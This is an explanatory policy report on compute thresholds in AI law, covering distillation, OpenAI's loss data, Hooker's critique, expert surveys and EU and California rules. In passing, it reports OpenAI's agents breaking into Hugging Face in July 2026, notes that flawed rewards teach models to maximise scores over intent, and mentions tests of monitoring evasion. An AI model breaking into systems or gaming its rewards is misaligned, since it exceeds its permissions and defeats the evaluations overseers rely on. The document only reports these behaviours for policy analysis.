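Distillation saves compute because a teacher model's soft labels give the student a probability for every possible next token, while ordinary text shows only the one that came next. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% as much compute to train.

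If DistilBERT's ratio held at a much larger scale, a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP could produce a nearly equal student with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. DistilBERT is a small, early model, so its ratio is not a reliable guide to today's models. But other distilled models also do better than their size suggests. For example, a small DeepSeek-trained model outscored Llama 3.1 405B on generality tests.

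Developers have commercial reasons to distil, because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train the small and medium versions of Llama 4. Synthetic data has a similar effect. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write training material for its phi-4 model, and generating the material took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Epoch AI considers that an extreme case, and the figure excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o.

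Distillation mostly spreads abilities that a larger model already has. If the larger model's developer is subject to the law, the regulator has a chance to examine those abilities in that model. This safeguard fails if the larger model is in another country or its developer never reported it.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for log-perplexity, a measure of pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) says the figures cover 13 models that OpenAI tested on a fixed sample from its own codebase.

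The loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a period when most of OpenAI's progress came from reinforcement learning, and then began to fall quickly. Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Radar Digital gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times and notes that measures of capability did not speed up to match.

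OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

The acceleration is surprising because a power law implies that loss falls by less each year if compute grows at a steady rate. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) objects that METR should have considered an ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. The recent rate would then be a catch-up after an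 unusually slow period, and should fade.

A drafter should care how much of the fall came from larger runs rather than better methods, because only larger runs raise the operation count. OpenAI mentions both in its statement but does not say how much each contributed.

Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the figures may not account for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is the average error per token, so it depends on how many tokens a text is cut into. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's total error on it is 910, for a loss of 0.91. If the new tokenizer cuts the same text into 950 tokens, an equally good model with the same total error has a loss of about 0.96 and looks worse. The change could therefore hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It came in 2024, so it would not explain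 a break in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve could be an artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Microsoft provided a partial check by testing its MAI-2 model on the same sample with the same tokenizer. MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, so two companies can compare their models if they share test data, though few competitors do.

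### A limit based on loss

Pachocki published the data to support his proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not specify a first limit or a date.

Loss has one clear advantage over an operation count, because it registers better pretraining methods. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the operation count falls tenfold and the loss does not change. OpenAI concedes four weaknesses:

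- Developers use different test data.
- Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses gains from outside pretraining, such as reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could reach. Near that floor, small improvements in loss may bring large gains in ability.

On Kaplan's figures, the third weakness means that a limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 (0.876) but allowed the more capable o3 (0.902). Kaplan also argues that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Flawed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach models to maximise their scores instead of doing what people want. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's objections, that companies could use the waiting period to find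 better training methods.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. Loss is also less useful to a legislator because, like test scores, it is unavailable until the developer has trained the model.

### Finding the largest runs

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this evidence. Epoch AI suggests, much as Heim and Koessler did, that a threshold could be used to pick out models for scrutiny. Efficiency gains that every developer shares do not undermine this use. If better methods make all training 16 times as effective, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP still produces a stronger model than a run of 10^25, so a regulator who wants to see the strongest models first can still use compute to find them.

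The reply therefore depends on how much efficiency differs between developers at the same time. Suppose the strongest model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as the largest known run. A rival would need methods more than 5 times as efficient to match it with less than 10^26 FLOP, and more than 50 times as efficient to match it with less than 10^25.

Anthropic's disclosure that frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP indicates that the smaller of these margins is no longer enough. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, so many of these models may fall outside both states' definitions of a frontier model. McCandlish said that because the rules relied on 10^26 alone, they also failed to cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic supported 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point, but since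 June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. It expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible than a company's usual advice on its own regulation.

The reply also works better for the first model with a new ability than for later ones. As methods improve, the same ability needs fewer operations, until a developer can reach it below the threshold. The time this takes is the halving time multiplied by log₂(R ÷ T), where R is the compute of the first model and T is the threshold. For a first model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP:

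| Threshold | Delay if compute needs halve every 9 months | Delay if they halve every 4.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 51 months | 25 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 21 months | 10 months |

These delays give the regulator time to examine the ability and prepare for its spread. Distillation and reinforcement learning would shorten them, perhaps by a lot. Shorter delays are acceptable if the law is meant only to give early notice of new abilities, but not if it must cover every model with a certain ability.

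Some abilities may also first appear in a model below the threshold. A developer could give a modest model specialised reinforcement learning, or a user could run it thousands of times on one problem. A regulator could add an inexpensive requirement that developers above the threshold report the smaller models they train on their own systems' outputs. It would then learn about many distilled models from companies it already supervises, but not about models that others train on the same outputs.

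## From capability to risk, and the tests that laws add

Even if an operation count perfectly predicted what a model can do, it would not show how much harm the model is likely to cause. That harm also depends on the model's training data, its safeguards, who can use it, how many people do, and what they use it for.

A training run on virus genomes takes as many operations as a run of the same size on poetry, but only the first could teach a model to design a pathogen. The operation count also leaves out safeguards. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) compares two models that took the same number of operations, only one of which had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, although the model without safety training is much easier to misuse.

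Access to a model can change without further training. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, and Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) reports that the company wanted to reduce the risk of cybercrime. If Anthropic had published the model's parameters instead, the operation count would have been the same, but criminals could have removed the safeguards and kept the model permanently. For this reason, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that open models may need a lower threshold for some duties.

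The number of users matters because rare faults add up. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, this would happen about once every three years at a clinic that holds 1,000 conversations a day with it, and about 100 times a day on a service that holds 100 million.

The same model can suggest recipes or help run a power station. The AI Act deals with purpose through separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets credit. Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a general-purpose model with systemic risk to a jet engine that could go into many machines. Legislators have to write rules for such models before they know what the models will be used for.

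### A small dangerous model and a large harmless one

A small specialised model can be dangerous. Users of MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs, normally look for ones with low toxicity. When researchers searched for the most toxic molecules instead, they had tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known biochemical agents and new compounds that the software predicted to be at least as deadly. These were only predictions, and someone would still have to make the compounds. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that models in some fields need so little compute that a compute threshold is not a practical way to restrict them.

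By mid-2024, the protein model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded Executive Order 14110's threshold for biological models, using about six times the 10^23 operations it specified, and many other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Hooker objects that these models did not appear to pose a clearly different risk from earlier ones, so the threshold may have been too low. A higher threshold would have exempted xTrimoPGLM, but it would also have exempted any smaller model trained on more dangerous data.

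The order applied this threshold only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, which left a loophole. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and keeps biological sequences at 49% of the data. The biological part alone takes about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly three times the threshold. But if "primarily" means more than half, the general threshold of 10^26 applies, about 170 times the model's total. Hooker gives two examples of models with biological abilities that would probably not have counted as biological: Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model adapted for proteins. Regulators would also struggle to verify the biological share of the data. A drafter could avoid the percentage by covering any model that learned from more than a stated amount of data on dangerous pathogens.

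A large model can have few dangerous uses. For example, a developer might spend 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that translates and teaches in 200 languages, leave technical papers on pathogens and hacking out of the training data, and run the model only on its own servers. Hooker points out that each additional language takes extra compute, because the languages compete for the model's capacity. The model might therefore be no better in any one language than an English-only model trained with a tenth of the compute. The EU would still presume that it is among the most capable models. A fraudster could use it to write convincing emails in 200 languages, but it would be little help to someone building a weapon.

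### Hooker's argument and the replies

Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, concludes that compute thresholds in their current form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The main defences come from Heim and Koessler, whose paper appeared about two months before Hooker's, and from the Institute for Law & AI, whose article does not address Hooker by name. Heim co-wrote both, so they are not independent.

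Hooker begins with evidence that small models increasingly beat larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits better data, training after the initial run, and new designs, which add few training operations or even reduce the number needed.

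Parameter counts overstate the difference in compute, however. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. The formula C ≈ 6PD gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but only about five times the compute. Falcon still performed worse, which supports Hooker's point that compute does not determine which model performs better. But Falcon is the older model, and a first filter does not have to rank models from different years.

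Hooker adds that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The Institute for Law & AI agrees, puts the range at 5 to 30 times, and proposes a "safety buffer". If a regulator is worried about what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could do, and later improvements can be equivalent to 30 times more compute, the threshold should be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This buffer protects against hidden potential, but it also covers many models that nobody will ever improve that much.

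The most important step in the argument is that nobody can say at what scale a dangerous ability will appear. Scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and Hooker notes that researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Some abilities are more predictable, such as programming, which has improved fairly regularly across ten orders of magnitude of compute. But others have improved erratically, so legislators could not know that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Hooker finds no justification for either number in the laws that use them.

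The Institute for Law & AI draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. During GPT-3's development, early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and the score then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If a larger model may have abilities that nobody foresaw, a regulator has good reason to examine every model at a new scale. This is a strong argument for a threshold near the size of the largest training runs, but a much weaker one for 10^25 FLOP, which dozens of models have already passed.

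Some researchers think that such jumps come from the way tests are scored. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the test gives credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time passes about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it passes 36% of the time, and at 99% it passes 82%. A gradual improvement in skill therefore produces a jump in the score. The Institute for Law & AI replies that the final result is often what matters. For example, a hacker who completes only 19 of 20 steps has not broken in.

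Hooker also criticises thresholds for ignoring harms that already exist. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private information, but this happens far below 10^25 FLOP. Defenders can answer that a threshold aimed at new abilities does not stop a legislature from passing other laws about toxic text or privacy. When Hooker wrote, no model in use met the American criterion. The complaint that thresholds catch almost nothing no longer applies to the EU threshold, but it still has some force against the 10^26 FLOP threshold, since Anthropic says most of its 2026 models were trained with less.

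Hooker's complaint that laws do not say which operations count is also much weaker since the Commission's 2025 guidelines. But systems made of several models are still a problem. A product might pass each request through three separate models that each took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Together they took 1.5 × 10^25, but the EU applies its threshold to each model, so nobody has to notify the Commission.

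Finally, Hooker argues that a fixed threshold suits only a stable, well-understood quantity. Doctors use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care, and birth weights follow a bell curve that hardly changes over time, whereas training compute is very unevenly distributed and changes every year. Hooker is right about stability but overstates the importance of the bell curve. A birth-weight threshold works mainly because doctors know what tends to happen to babies below it, and nobody has comparable knowledge about models above 10^25 FLOP.

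Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, much as the EU sets its poverty line at 60% of the median income. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, compare specialised models only with similar ones, and examine the top 5% to 10%. They would always have some models to examine, but the workload would depend on how many models developers release, since 5% of 300 models is 15 and 5% of 2,000 is 100. A company could also fill several of the top places with near-identical versions of one strong model and push its rivals below the cutoff.

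Hooker's position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than Hooker's conclusion suggests. Hooker accepts that compute could be one part of the index, and Heim and Koessler want tests of the finished model to decide which precautions it needs. They differ mainly about what a regulator should do during training, when an operation count is available but an index that includes test scores is not. Hooker's objection is strongest if many dangerous models fall below the threshold, because a regulator relying on it would then assign its few experts to the wrong models.

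### What experts and developers think

The largest survey on the subject, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), found the same mixture of agreement and disagreement. Researchers from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD invited 379 experts to take part in autumn 2024, including 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

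| Statement about training compute thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| They should not be used alone to determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks | 1.20 |
| A company that exceeds one should carry out additional risk assessments | 0.97 |
| A company that exceeds one should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| They should be used to identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
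| Some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts disagreed more about whether to define any thresholds by compute than about any other statement in the survey. They agreed more clearly that there should be thresholds based on capabilities (an average score of 1.13), but they also agreed (1.21) that the limits of existing tests make such thresholds hard to set.

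In the first row, most experts rejected compute as the only test of *unacceptable* risk. Only the proposed international bans use it that way, so the result is not a rejection of the laws in force. The other rows show modest support for using an operation count to trigger notices and further assessment, which is roughly what the EU does.

People who worked in the private sector were less supportive of the statement about further scrutiny, giving it an average of −0.17, against 0.79 for everyone else. This comparison may rest on only about a dozen private-sector respondents, because all five averages that Schuett and colleagues report for that group in this analysis are multiples of one-twelfth. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

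A public consultation ran alongside the survey and drew 45 participants. Twenty-six argued that compute should complement other kinds of threshold, three thought compute alone was enough, and four strongly opposed its use.

Leading AI developers take a similar position through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls compute thresholds "at best used as an initial filter". It cites Hooker for the objection that a threshold can miss harmful small models and leave evaluators with too many harmless large ones to check, and Heim and Koessler for the idea of a filter. In their own safety frameworks, developers have mostly used capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger protections. This preference is not surprising, since the companies would bear the costs of a low compute threshold,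 but it agrees with what most of the independent experts said.

### The right to rebut

A law can correct a crude threshold by letting developers contest it. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the text of the AI Act as of July 2026, lets the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and if its arguments are not good enough, the Commission must reject them and the model is still classified as posing systemic risk.

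Article 52, read literally, concerns only a model's risks, but the European Commission says in its answers to frequently asked questions that a provider may also argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, however many operations its training used. This argument becomes easier to make every year because the most advanced models keep improving. The largest known training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a provider that used 1.2 × 10^25 and an ordinary training method could plausibly show that its model is far behind.

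A provider cannot gain time by submitting a weak argument, because the duties for models with systemic risk apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end only when the provider hears of the decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for deciding, so the provider of a harmless model may have to comply for months while it waits.

Timing is a more awkward problem. The provider may present its arguments with its notification, which often comes before training, when there are no test scores yet. It would then have to rely on forecasts, the results of similar models or facts about the planned training, such as the data it will leave out.

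### The power to designate

Besides letting providers rebut systemic-risk status, the law lets the Commission give that status to a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting.

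The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models above the threshold. A recital of the Act, which appears in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, asks for an overall assessment of criteria such as:

- the quality or size of the training data
- the number of business and other users
- the kinds of input the model takes and output it produces
- its autonomy and how easily users can scale it up
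- the tools it can use

Annex XIII of the Act contains the full list, which also includes benchmark results. It presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

These criteria cover much of what an operation count leaves out, including data, users and some aspects of use, but not all of it. The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The Commission therefore could not designate a program like MegaSyn, which does only one kind of task, however dangerous its output.

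To designate a model, the Commission must also identify it, gather evidence and make the case. In July 2026, Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, which would leave little time to search for models below the threshold.

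A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, except for confidential information. Its pages on Article 52 and on general-purpose models do not name any designated model, and they do not show whether it designated any models in 2026.

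### Revenue, cost, reach and capability

California's SB 53 adds a revenue test to its compute threshold. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must make certain reports, and large ones must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not let developers rebut the threshold or let officials designate models below it.

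Suppose a start-up with $80 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, while a company with $5 billion in revenue uses 8 × 10^25. Under the act, the start-up has the basic duties, and the company has none unless it has trained a larger model. The revenue condition can only reduce the duties of developers above the compute threshold. A start-up with billions from investors and hardly any customers could build a very capable model and still not count as large.

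The cost condition in SB 1047 also only narrowed the bill's scope. The bill calculated cost from the price of computing at the start of training, so a later fall in prices would not have removed a model that was already covered. Under a separate test for modified models, fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

A test based on user numbers can cover a service regardless of its compute. In 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act because it had at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026), the Commission gave it until the end of December to meet extra obligations, such as assessing risks to elections, children and mental health. The designation applies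 to the service, not the models behind it, so a service with as many users and a small model would have the same obligations.

A capability test, such as the classified cyber benchmarks of Executive Order 14409, could in principle apply to a model of any size. But someone has to run the benchmarks, and a developer whose model falls below every reporting threshold has little reason to offer it for testing. The Institute for Law & AI sees two ways to combine capability tests with compute thresholds. A law can require tests of every model above a compute threshold, or it can cover models below the threshold if they get bad test results. The EU does both, since it requires evaluations of models with systemic risk and can designate other models as having such risk.

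### One model on each side of the EU threshold

Suppose two companies plan to train general-purpose chatbot models from March to June 2027 and release them in September. One expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.1 × 10^25.

The company with the larger model fixes its plan in mid-February. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission, with enough information to show that the model will exceed the threshold. It attaches an argument, based on an earlier model's scores, that the new model will be well behind the leaders. While the Commission considers this, the company has to assess systemic risks, test the model and protect it against theft. If the Commission accepts the argument in May, these duties end when the company learns of the decision; otherwise they continue.

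The company with the smaller model does not notify anyone. It has only the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider unless it later adds enough training to cross the threshold. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, it may not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities.

By December 2027 the smaller model is unusually good at operating other software, and 20,000 European businesses have registered to use it. The scientific panel alerts the Commission. According to Mondaq, the Commission can require a general-purpose provider to hand over documents and can evaluate the model itself if these are insufficient. The Commission weighs the number of business users, the model's autonomy and its test results, and designates it as a model with systemic risk. The company only now has to assess systemic risks and protect the model against theft, and that protection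 is useless if it has already published the parameters.

| Question | Model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to start the procedure? | The provider, within two weeks | The Commission, possibly after an alert |
| Who has to prove the case? | The provider, that the model poses no systemic risk | The Commission, that its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold |
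| Who has to produce test results? | The provider, which must evaluate the model | Usually the Commission |
| When do the extra duties apply? | From the moment the model meets the threshold | From the designation |
| What happens if the evidence is unclear? | The model keeps its status | The model stays outside |
| How can the provider escape later? | By persuading the Commission with its arguments | By asking for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons |

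If both models got the same score on a hacking test, and experts disagreed about whether that score matched the most advanced models, probably only the larger one would remain under the stricter rules. The two differ by 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which cost about $2 million at Clark's 2024 prices.
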